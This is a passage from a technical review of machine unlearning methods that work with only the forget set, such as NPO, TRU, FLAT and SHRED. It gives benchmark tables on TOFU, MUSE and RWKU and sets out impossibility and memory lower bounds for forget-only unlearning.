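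Retained text also improved the forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, both forget quality and utility rose, though forget quality fell at a weight of 5. They suspect that the retained answers preserve the form of a normal reply while NPO removes the facts. A model retrained without an author still answers questions about that author in fluent sentences, but gets the facts wrong, so a model that can no longer form a normal reply does not match the retrained one.

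### NPO, GRU and TRU without retained text

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on TOFU with no retained text. The table gives utility and the logarithm of forget quality, where zero is perfect. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Weighted gradient ascent gives less weight to tokens that are already unlikely. Phi-1.5 is a smaller model than Llama-2-7B.

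| | Forget: Phi-1.5, 5% | Forget: Phi-1.5, 10% | Forget: Llama, 5% | Forget: Llama, 10% | Utility: Phi-1.5, 5% | Utility: Phi-1.5, 10% | Utility: Llama, 5% | Utility: Llama, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −28.84 | −40.52 | −32.13 | −48.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Task vector | −46.18 | −36.06 | −22.13 | −9.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
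| Gradient ascent | −28.06 | −28.57 | −16.93 | −14.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | −12.42 | −29.86 | −7.75 | −28.57 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| NPO | −11.91 | −15.76 | −10.91 | −8.70 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| TRU | −9.04 | −13.04 | −7.34 | −4.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Task vectors and gradient ascent made both models useless. NPO kept between about half and four fifths of the reference's utility. Weighted ascent did nearly as well in one of the four settings and badly in the others. No method came close to passing the forget-quality test. The best log p-value in the table is −4.92, which is below the 0.05 threshold whether the logarithm is base 10 (−1.3) or natural (−3.0).

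TRU is the retain-free variant of the paper's main method, GRU, which does use retained text. If g_u is the gradient of the forget loss and g_r that of the retain loss, a step along −g_u raises the retain loss whenever g_u·g_r is negative. In that case GRU replaces g_u with

g_u − (g_u·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which is perpendicular to g_r, so a small step leaves the retain loss about where it was. When the model was Llama and 5% of authors had to go, adding GRU improved gradient ascent's forget score from −16.93 to −3.52. That is much better than any retain-free result in the same setting.

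TRU takes g_r from the forget set itself. For each forget item s, it computes a task vector T_s and the gradient g of the loss on all the other forget items. If learning s also makes the others easier to predict, T_s·g is negative, and TRU removes the part of T_s that lies along g. It then scales the vectors to equal length and subtracts their average from the weights. (The formula in the paper adds a multiple of T_s instead of g, which would only change the vector's length, so this is probably a misprint.)

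The projection removes what the forget items have in common. Much of that is grammar and the question-and-answer format, which the model should keep. But a fact that appears in several items is also shared, so TRU may preserve it by mistake. Wang and colleagues devised TRU partly because retained sets are biased. TOFU's retained set contains only other invented authors, while the operator wants to preserve science, history and everything else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the forget set may be a biased substitute too.

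### FLAT and template answers

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLAT, which pairs each forget prompt x and answer y_f with a template answer y_e, such as "I don't know" or an irrelevant reply. Training then pushes the model towards y_e and away from y_f.

The relative strength of the two pushes comes from an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Let P_e and P_f be the average probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of y_e and y_f. For total variation, a member of the family, the loss is

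½ tanh(P_f) − ½ tanh(P_e).

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the loss stays between about −0.38 and 0.38. FLAT also averages token probabilities, whereas gradient ascent sums their logarithms. The gradient of a token's probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so a token that has already become unlikely contributes almost nothing. This slows training on forgotten answers, much as NPO's weight does, but doesn't require a copy of the original model.

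FLAT's loss has no term that protects other text. A theorem in the FLAT paper addresses how accurately the divergence can be estimated from a finite forget set, but it does not limit what the model loses elsewhere. Training on template answers can also affect unrelated questions. In the NPO experiments, models trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about forgotten authors also gave that reply to common-sense questions.

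FLAT's developers tested it on TOFU, on news articles from the MUSE benchmark and on the Harry Potter books. Their slides list OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, as a test model for the Harry Potter books. They report better forgetting than earlier methods with little loss of utility. Such papers are hard to compare because, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) observes, researchers often evaluate a new method on a single benchmark. That project provides shared code for running many methods on the same tests.

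### SHRED

Hu, Rostami and colleagues used that code for a broader comparison in *SHRED* (May 2026). Their method starts from the observation that most of a sentence is not private. In "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", the date is private, but "was born on" could appear in any biography. Even a model that has memorised the sentence gives the date a lower probability than the words around it.

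SHRED runs the original model over each forget text and records the probability of every token. It skips the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because the model has seen no context yet. It then marks the least likely half of the remaining tokens as forget positions. At each of these, it sets the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescales the others, as DELETE does with image classes. At all other positions the target is the original model's own prediction. With q_t as the target at position t, SHRED minimises the sum over positions of

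KL(q_t ‖ p_t),

where p_t is the edited model's prediction, and both distributions cover only the tokens with the highest target probabilities. A second variant also removes the likeliest alternatives to the memorised token, for cases where the model should forget paraphrases too.

The unmarked positions substitute for the retain set. Hu and colleagues tested how much these positions contribute by varying the share of marked positions. Marking every position, which leaves no substitute for the retain set, gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and utility than marking 50% to 75%.

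The main comparison covers four benchmarks and models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The TOFU tests use a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 7B, and the MUSE books and news tests use Llama 2 7B. RWKU, which tests forgetting of real people, uses Llama 3 8B. Hubble provides 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without the forget text. In the table, lower "forget" scores are better, except that where a reference is given, the target is to match it. "Utility" is MMLU accuracy for Hubble and a combined score for TOFU and RWKU. For the MUSE books, "retain" measures knowledge of retained text. RWKU scores are out of 100. NPO, gradient difference, RMU and CEU all use retained text here. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on forget text.

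| | TOFU: forget | TOFU: utility | Books: forget | Books: retain | Hubble facts: forget | Hubble facts: utility | RWKU: forget | RWKU: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.63 | 0.594 | 0.669 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| Retrained reference | | 0.61 | 0.289 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.515 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.181 | 0.454 | 0.030 | 0.196 | 0.394 | 0.503 | 8.1 | 24.5 |
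| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.372 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| NPO | 0.294 | 0.557 | 0.250 | 0.446 | 0.964 | 0.503 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| RMU | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.509 | 35.0 | 46.5 |
| CEU | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 26.5 | 58.2 |
| SHRED | 0.055 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.519 | 0.113 | 0.512 | 27.7 | 56.5 |

SHRED is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on every benchmark. On Hubble's facts, it nearly matches the reference, while most methods that use retained text barely forget them. On RWKU, however, CEU forgets slightly more and keeps slightly more utility. On the books, SHRED keeps more knowledge of retained text than the other methods, but still much less than the original model.

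SHRED's forgetting is also harder to reverse. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned TOFU models for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten question-answer pairs, the probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. It rose by 0.05 for the reference model, which had not been trained on the pairs before this test, so some trace of the data probably remains after SHRED. NPO and RMU both started this test with forget probabilities near zero, unlike in the table, so their settings must have differed. When the model had to forget 1%, then 5%, then 10% of the authors, utility fell by a total of 0.08 with SHRED and about 0.15 with each of NPO and RMU.

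SHRED did less well on membership inference, where a score of 0 matches the reference and −100 means an attacker can easily recognise the forget text. It moved the score from −99.8 to −12.2 on news, but only from −57.5 to −37.9 on books.

SHRED can protect or remove only what appears in the forget text. Hu and colleagues note that on WMDP it cannot remove a hazardous concept that the forget documents never mention. WIN-U, which also handles WMDP, relies on stored curvature.

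### Retained text from a different subject

An operator who cannot use the original retained text might use similar text instead. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B with ScienceQA, a set of school questions. The model had to forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science and keep language and social science. In one experiment, the methods trained the model on questions from both retained subjects. In two others, they trained it on one retained subject, and it was tested for retention on the other.

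Their own method, MRP, multiplies the model's internal activity at chosen layers by a projection matrix that removes a few directions. It starts with directions that are active on the forget questions and perpendicular to the activity on 200 retained questions, then trains them further with a retain loss. All four subjects were removed together. The score in the table is performance on retained material minus remaining performance on the forgotten subjects, where 1 is ideal. O3 is an earlier method for repeated deletions.

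| | Trained on both subjects | Trained on language only | Trained on social science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.675 | 0.415 | 0.452 |
| NPO | 0.943 | 0.834 | 0.789 |
| RMU | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.920 |
| O3 | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| MRP | 0.988 | 0.857 | 0.851 |

The mismatch lowered gradient ascent's score the most, and it lowered the scores of NPO and MRP by 0.11 to 0.15. RMU scored higher with the wrong subject than with both, which suggests that something besides the retained text affects these scores, perhaps the choice of test subject. When the four subjects were unlearned one after another, MRP scored 0.905 with both subjects and 0.836 or 0.792 with only one, depending on which.

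A gentler forget loss thus seems to make the choice of retained text matter less. But the test is mild because both retained subjects consist of multiple-choice school questions from the same collection. The substitute therefore has the right format and level even when its topic is wrong.

### Requests to forget what the model never learned

Without retained text, unlearning depends entirely on the forget set, which may be wrong in practice. A person who asks a company to remove their details cannot see which ones the model memorised. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) studies the consequences of an incorrect forget set.

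The experiment used 20 TOFU authors, with 15 questions about each divided into three groups of five. The model had memorised the first two groups but had never seen the third. The forget request included the first and third groups but left out the second. The experiment then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, with and without the third group. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer's tokens.

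| | Memorised and requested | Memorised, not requested | Other TOFU authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request covers memorised text only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Request also covers never-seen text | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

The never-seen text hardly improved the forgetting and greatly increased the damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. Kim and colleagues also measured the inner product between each group's gradient and the retain gradient, which predicts how much a small ascent step raises the retain loss. The inner product was far larger for never-seen text than for memorised text throughout the run, so the never-seen text caused most of the damage from the mixed request.

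They explain that the gradient on such text does not target a specific memory and overlaps broadly with the model's general abilities. The gradient's size probably matters too. The gradient of −log p is small when p is close to 1, as it is for a memorised answer, and large when p is low. NPO's weight would not prevent this at the start of unlearning, because it compares the current model's probability for each answer with the original model's, and so starts at 1 for every answer, memorised or not.

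The request also failed to remove related facts that it left out. It covered half of the details about each person, and the other half became only slightly less likely than facts about unrelated authors.

The proposed remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for information about the person, splits the replies into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and discards claims that the model does not repeat consistently. GPT-4o turns the remaining claims into question-answer pairs, which serve as the forget set. The operator supplies only the person's name, not the original forget set or a retain set. After unlearning with CONFS and gradient ascent on 10% of TOFU, the model assigned a probability of 0.372 to forgotten answers and 0.621 to retained ones. When the pairs came from a simpler method, prompting a model to recall them freely, the probabilities were 0.540 and 0.527.

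About 54% of the material CONFS collected was still text the model had never trained on, compared with 91% for free recall. Gradient ascent harmed retained knowledge even when it used TOFU's true forget set. The probability of retained answers fell to 0.331, lower than with CONFS, although forgetting was also more complete at 0.303.

### Low recall and the retrained reference

Many of these experiments count a model's inability to produce the forgotten text as success, but a model retrained without that text might still produce some of it. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of an ordinary sentence from Harry Potter about making telephone calls and shouting. A model that had never been trained on the book could still predict much of the sentence from other novels. Perfect unlearning raises the loss on each text only to the value it would have in a retrained model. That value differs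 from text to text, and the operator does not know it.

On the MUSE books, the reference model, trained without the forgotten text, gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.289. CEU lowered this to zero, which makes it look like the most thorough method, but it also destroyed all measured knowledge of the retained text. SHRED's 0.237 is a better result because it is closer to the reference. This comparison is impossible on RWKU because no version of Llama 3 was trained without text about the people to be forgotten. TOFU has a reference model, but it only skips the chosen authors during fine-tuning, which is far easier than removing something from the original training text.

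The content of the answers also differs. When asked for Rajeev Majumdar's date of birth, the TOFU reference model generated a false date in August 1971. The model trained with SHRED generated a false date in March 1951, the one trained with DPO refused to answer, and the one trained with gradient difference produced a string of repeated Cyrillic tokens. All three methods stopped the model from giving the correct date, but only SHRED's answer resembles the reference model's. A refusal might be preferable for hazardous knowledge, since a confident false answer can mislead people.

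A model can have a high utility score without matching the reference on retained text. SHRED's combined utility on TOFU was 0.66, above the reference's 0.61, but the average probability it gave to correct answers about the retained authors was 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the reference. Gains on real authors, where the figure rose from 0.07 to 0.25, and on world facts, where it rose from 0.02 to 0.11, made up for this. Hu and colleagues attribute these gains to undoing some of the harm that fine-tuning on invented authors had done to the model's general knowledge. That may be an improvement for a user who wants a helpful model, but the model also lost part of what its owner had asked it to keep.

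## When forget-only unlearning is impossible

Forget-only methods can remove a whole class from an image classifier with little damage, but Radić and colleagues prove that no such method works for every learning algorithm and every deletion request. Their simplest example is a *threshold classifier*, which labels a number positive if it is at or above a threshold. The training algorithm sets the threshold to the smallest positive training example.

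Suppose two datasets both have 3 as their smallest positive example, and the next smallest is 5 in one dataset and 9 in the other. Training gives a threshold of 3 in both cases. After deleting 3, retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same trained model and forget set for both datasets, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. A better algorithm would not help, because neither the model nor the forget set contains the next smallest positive example.

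In the earlier example of fitting a mean, the operator could have solved the same problem by knowing the number of training examples. That isn't enough here, because the two datasets can be the same size.

### The impossibility theorem

A method could try to avoid the problem by adding random noise, so that nobody can tell whether it was aiming at 5 or 9. Radić and colleagues therefore prove their result for randomised methods, using a definition close to that of certified unlearning. As before, A is the training procedure, U the unlearning method, D the training set, F the forget set and R the retain set. The pair (A, U) satisfies *(α, ε)-Rényi unlearning* for requests of up to m examples if, for every D and every such F,

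d_α(U(A(D), F), U(A(R), ∅)) ≤ ε.

Here d_α is the Rényi divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

(1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(P/Q)^α], with α > 1,

taken in both directions, keeping the larger value. It is zero for identical distributions and infinite if one of them can produce a result that the other never does. A bound on it implies an (ε′, δ) certificate for suitable values of ε′ and δ.

Like a certificate, this definition does not guarantee an accurate model, so the theorem adds a utility condition: a request to delete nothing should leave the model nearly unchanged. For every model w and distance r,

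Pr[‖U(w, ∅) − w‖ > r] ≤ Γ(r),

where a useful method has a small Γ(r) even at short distances.

Now suppose that N datasets all contain F and all produce the same trained model, but that their retrained models are at least Δ apart. Choose any r below Δ/2, and let u = Γ(r) and γ = (α − 1)/α. If u is strictly between 0 and 1, then

ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u), and ε ≥ (1/γ) log((N − 1)/N) − log u.

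The threshold example shows how the proof works. The right answers, 5 and 9, are 4 apart, so no output can be within 1.9 of both. Suppose an empty request moves the threshold by more than 1.9 only 1% of the time. Then the reference output is within 1.9 of 5 for the first dataset and within 1.9 of 9 for the second, each with probability at least 99%. The forget-only method has the same output distribution for both datasets, so it must put at most half its probability within 1.9 of at least one of these answers. If that answer is 9, the method's output for the second dataset is more than 1.9 away from it at least 50% of the time, compared with at most 1% for the reference.

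A small Rényi divergence rules out such a gap because it implies P(E) ≤ e^(γε) Q(E)^γ for every event E. With α = 2, probabilities of 50% and 1% give ε ≥ 3.2, which is the second bound in the theorem. The same argument applies to the usual (ε, δ) certificate, which requires ε ≥ 3.9 when δ = 0.00001. If the method almost never changes a model when asked to delete nothing, u approaches zero and the required ε grows without limit. The first bound comes from dividing the method's probability among N separate targets, so it grows with the number of datasets that training cannot distinguish.

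The theorem also has a version for randomised training, in which the N trained models only need to have similar distributions.

### Medians and support vector machines

The same collision occurs with the median, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, a convex loss. The datasets −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0. After deleting two zeros from each, the medians are −10 and 10, which is as far apart as they can be if the data must lie between −10 and 10.

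The gap has no upper limit for a *hard-margin support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Radić and colleagues analyse a version whose boundary passes through the origin. Training finds the shortest weight vector w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example x with label y (1 or −1).

Suppose the forget set is the point (0.1, 0), labelled 1. In the first dataset, the other points are (0.1, 0.1), labelled 1, and (−0.1, −0.1), labelled −1. In the second, they are (0.1, −0.1), labelled 1, and (−0.1, 0.1), labelled −1. Training on either dataset gives w = (10, 0). Retraining without the forget set gives (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second, so the two correct boundaries are at right angles.

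The two weight vectors are 10 apart. Moving all the points ten times closer to the origin makes the vectors 100 apart, and moving the points closer still widens the gap without limit. Noise of any fixed size therefore fails on some dataset. With α = 2 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each of the two weights, a gap of 100 requires ε to be at least 277. Radić and colleagues conclude that no forget-only method with non-trivial utility can guarantee one finite ε for this SVM on all datasets, even when it deletes only one example.

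The gap is unlimited only because it includes the length of w, which does not affect the classifier's decisions. If training rescales w to length 1, the gap is fixed at √2. But the boundaries are still at right angles, and noise large enough to hide this angle would badly damage the classifier.

Radić and colleagues also prove that collisions exist for any learner that minimises the number of training errors, provided that some fixed number of labelled examples is always enough to single out one classifier from the rest. Their training set contains many copies of examples that identify one classifier, plus a few examples that identify another. The learner returns the first classifier until the copies are deleted, and then returns the second. This result is broad, but its forget set is always more than half of the training data, so it has little bearing on small requests.

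### How much a model has to remember

These theorems do not apply to a learner that encodes its whole training set in the model. The second main result gives a lower bound on how much information a model needs for forget-only unlearning to work.

The measure is the *mutual information* I(M; D), the average number of bits that the trained model M reveals about the training set D when D is drawn at random. Consider a list of possible requests F_1, …, F_K, and let W_i be the model that retraining would give after request F_i. If the method works, anyone with the trained model could try each request in turn and read off each W_i, so the model must contain the information in all of them. Different requests can reveal the same information, so the bound counts only what is new:

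I(M; D) ≥ Σ_i H(W_i | W_1, …, W_(i−1), F_1, …, F_i) − K × (an allowance for error).

H is the entropy, in bits, of the uncertainty left about W_i given the earlier answers and the requests so far. The bound holds for any order of requests. The allowance is zero for exact unlearning.

Suppose the threshold classifier's domain has 80 points, split into 20 groups of four neighbouring points. Each group contributes one training example, chosen at random, so each example carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The first nine examples are negative and the other eleven are positive. The trained model is the tenth example, the smallest positive one, so it contains 2 bits.

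Consider ten requests, each deleting ten examples. The first deletes the smallest positive example and nine negative ones, the second deletes the two smallest positive examples and eight negative ones, and so on. Retraining gives the eleventh example after the first request, the twelfth after the second, and the twentieth after the last. Each answer is new and carries 2 bits, so exact unlearning requires the model to contain at least 20 bits, half of the 40 in the whole dataset.

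Approximate unlearning lowers the bound to about 11 bits when α = 2, ε = 1 and an empty request has a 1% chance of changing the threshold. That is still more than the threshold can hold, since it has only 81 possible values and so carries at most 6.3 bits. Radić and colleagues point out that a learner may therefore have to output something other than an ordinary model. In this case it could output the eleven smallest positive examples, because at least one of them would survive any ten deletions. This takes 22 bits, close to the minimum, but requires keeping ten more people's records.

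They prove a similar bound for a simplified form of principal component analysis, which returns the coordinate along which the data are largest. Ordinary training keeps only that coordinate, but exact forget-only unlearning also needs information about the other coordinates that could become the largest after deletions.

### Ridge regression and the missing Hessian

Radić and colleagues use ridge regression to show that forget-only unlearning can be impossible even when the loss is convex and has a single minimum.

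In their example, every training example belongs to a category and has a label of 1 or −1. The model has one weight per category, and training sets it to

(sum of the labels) / (number of examples + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If half the labels in a category are 1 and half are −1, the weight is zero however many examples there are. Deleting one example labelled 1 leaves a sum of −1, and the new weight then depends on the number of examples. The table shows three cases with λ = 1.

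| Examples in the category | Trained weight | Curvature after deletion | Retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −1/4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | −1/6 |

The Newton step, w + H_r^(-1) g_f, gives the right answer in every case. The forget gradient g_f is −1, and dividing it by the curvature in the third column gives the fourth column. The operator knows every term in the formula except H_r, the Hessian of the retained data, which is in neither the model nor the forget set. All three cases provide the same input, so no forget-only procedure can estimate H_r, including the semi-definite program of Ahmed and colleagues.

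Knowing the size of the training set does not help either, because the full construction pairs each such category with a second one so that the two always have eight examples in total. For a single pair, multiplying the forget example's curvature by the ratio of retained to forgotten examples would give a curvature of 7, or 8 with the penalty, and a weight of −1/8 in every case.

If the three cases are equally likely, each pair of categories adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the information needed for exact unlearning. A dataset of 80 examples therefore requires about 16 bits, but the ordinary trained weights are all zero and contain none of this information. It is easy to store, since one count per category is enough, and WIN-U's stored curvature would supply it.

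This result shows that unlearning can require the retained data even when the loss is convex, because the trained weights alone may not determine how strongly the remaining data constrain them. Non-convexity adds a separate problem, the error of the Newton step.

Another example has a non-convex loss because the learner represents each row of a matrix as a number times a vector. It fills in the 10 by 10 matrix from two facts about each row: the entries sum to 10, and one particular entry, in a different position in each row, is 1. A very weak penalty favors rows with small entries. The smallest row that fits both facts consists entirely of ones, so the positions can't be recovered from the fitted matrix. If someone deletes the sum for a row, retraining gives a 1 in that row's particular position and zeros elsewhere. Exact forget-only unlearning would therefore need about 22 bits to record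 the ten positions, even for requests that delete one fact. The proof assumes that training always finds the best solution, so it doesn't cover the local minima and random variation that complicate real networks.

### Storing the missing information outside the model

An operator who can keep separate notes still faces limits. Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, ask how many bits the notes must contain, whatever their form. They study *realizability testing*, a simpler task than training, in which the operator only has to say whether any classifier of a given type fits all the remaining examples.

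Even for thresholds, the notes must grow in proportion to the dataset. Suppose a dataset has a positive example at every whole number from 1 to 10 and negative examples at a secret selection of the same numbers. After the positive examples from 1 to 9 are deleted, a threshold fits the rest only if there is no negative example at 10, so the operator's answer reveals whether there is one. Starting again from the full dataset, deleting the positive examples from 1 to 8 and any negative example at 10 reveals whether there is a negative example at 9. Ten such deletion requests reveal the whole selection, so the notes must contain at least 10 bits for a dataset of at most 20 examples.

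The general result uses the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. The memory, in bits, must be at least proportional to the smaller of this dimension and the dataset size. The VC dimension, the standard measure of how many examples a learner needs, does not predict the memory, since it is only 1 for thresholds.

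Limiting the number of deletions reduces the storage needed, but the requirement grows quickly with the limit. For linear classifiers in d dimensions and a single deletion, the operator can store every example whose removal would make the rest separable, and there are at most d + 2 of these. For up to k deletions, where k is at least 2, exact answers can require storing about as many bits as there are ways to choose k items from d. With 100 dimensions and three deletions, that is about 162,000 bits, compared with 3,200 bits for the classifier's 100 weights at 32-bit precision.

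Cherapanamjeri and colleagues derive their bounds from the type of classifier, whereas Radić and colleagues derive theirs from the particular training algorithm. This matters because a developer can sometimes choose an algorithm that makes unlearning easier. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) shows that thresholds need little storage when some threshold fits all the training data and the learner can choose among those that do.

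One suitable rule arranges all possible thresholds in a binary search tree and picks the one nearest the top that fits the data. Deleting examples can only move the choice up the same branch, so the operator only needs to store how many mistakes each higher threshold on that branch makes. When a deletion request arrives, the operator subtracts each threshold's mistakes on the deleted examples and picks the highest threshold with no mistakes left. For 20 million examples on a domain of 80 million points, this takes under a thousand bits. The rule that picks the smallest positive example needs at least 20 million bits to unlearn up to 10 million examples exactly.

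Choosing another algorithm does not always make forget-only unlearning possible. Ghazi and colleagues prove that for classifiers that label exactly one point positive, the storage needed for unlearning grows in proportion to the number of points in the domain.

They also propose giving part of the information to the people in the dataset. Each person receives a small "ticket" and returns it with any deletion request. Suppose there are eight examples and the learner uses the smallest positive one as its threshold. The fifth person's ticket lists the smallest positive example among the first four people, the smallest positive example among the last two, and the sixth person's example. If the fifth person leaves, the smallest number on the ticket becomes the new threshold. No single party has to store much, but the total size of the tickets still grows with the dataset, and each ticket contains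 information about other people. Ghazi and colleagues suggest encrypting the tickets.

### Why forget-only methods can still succeed

The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every dataset and request, but they do not show that a method will fail on a typical one. Radić and colleagues attribute existing successes to one or more of four causes: an easy request, a stable model, a substitute for the retained data, or a weaker goal than matching a retrained model.

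In the ridge example, the model would be more stable if a category had 2,000 to 6,000 balanced examples instead of two to six. The retrained weight would then be between −0.0005 and −0.00017. The operator still could not work out the right value, but leaving the weight at zero would be an error of at most 0.0005, which a little noise could hide.

Class unlearning in image classifiers is relatively easy because the operator knows in advance that the right forget accuracy is zero, and most tests check little beyond accuracy. DELETE can therefore reach that target without any information about the retained pictures. When the deleted pictures are scattered across classes, the retrained model's prediction for each one depends on which similar pictures remain. A forget-only method has no access to those remaining pictures, which may be one reason for the poor results on random samples.

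Language-model methods such as NPO and FLAT also pursue weaker goals, such as making certain answers unlikely. Radić and colleagues say their work leaves open whether those goals need much less memorisation.

### What remains unknown about large networks

Nobody has calculated these bounds for a ResNet or a transformer. Such networks memorise much of their training data, so a trained network might already contain the information needed for forget-only unlearning. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a method could access that information in a way that supports a certificate. Their bounds give the amount of information required but do not identify which facts about the data a network should keep or how it should store them.

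Experiments on language models suggest that current methods do not recover the information they need. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on several datasets in sequence. The order of the datasets affects the final weights, but a method that uses only gradients on the forget set has no access to that order.

When two linear regression models are trained on the same two stages in opposite orders, gradient ascent on the forgotten data provably makes them drift apart exponentially. In the simplest case, each model has one weight, and the loss is half the squared difference between that weight and one forgotten number. Each ascent step then multiplies the difference between the two models by 1 + η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to more than 1 after 50 steps.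 Once the models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders. The forget set was the dataset that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the forget set came first in training, but by only 2.9 when it came last. With NPO, the figures were 2.2 and 0.7. The change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning also varied by over 20% between orders.

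These results show that the outcome depends on the training history, which the method does not have access to. They are weaker evidence that matching a retrained model is impossible, because the argument compares every training order with the same retrained model. Retraining without the forget set but with the other stages in their original order could produce a different model for each history, and the experiments did not measure how close each unlearned model came to the retrained model for its own history. The theorem also covers only gradient ascent, while the results of Radić and colleagues apply to any method that receives only the trained model and the forget set.
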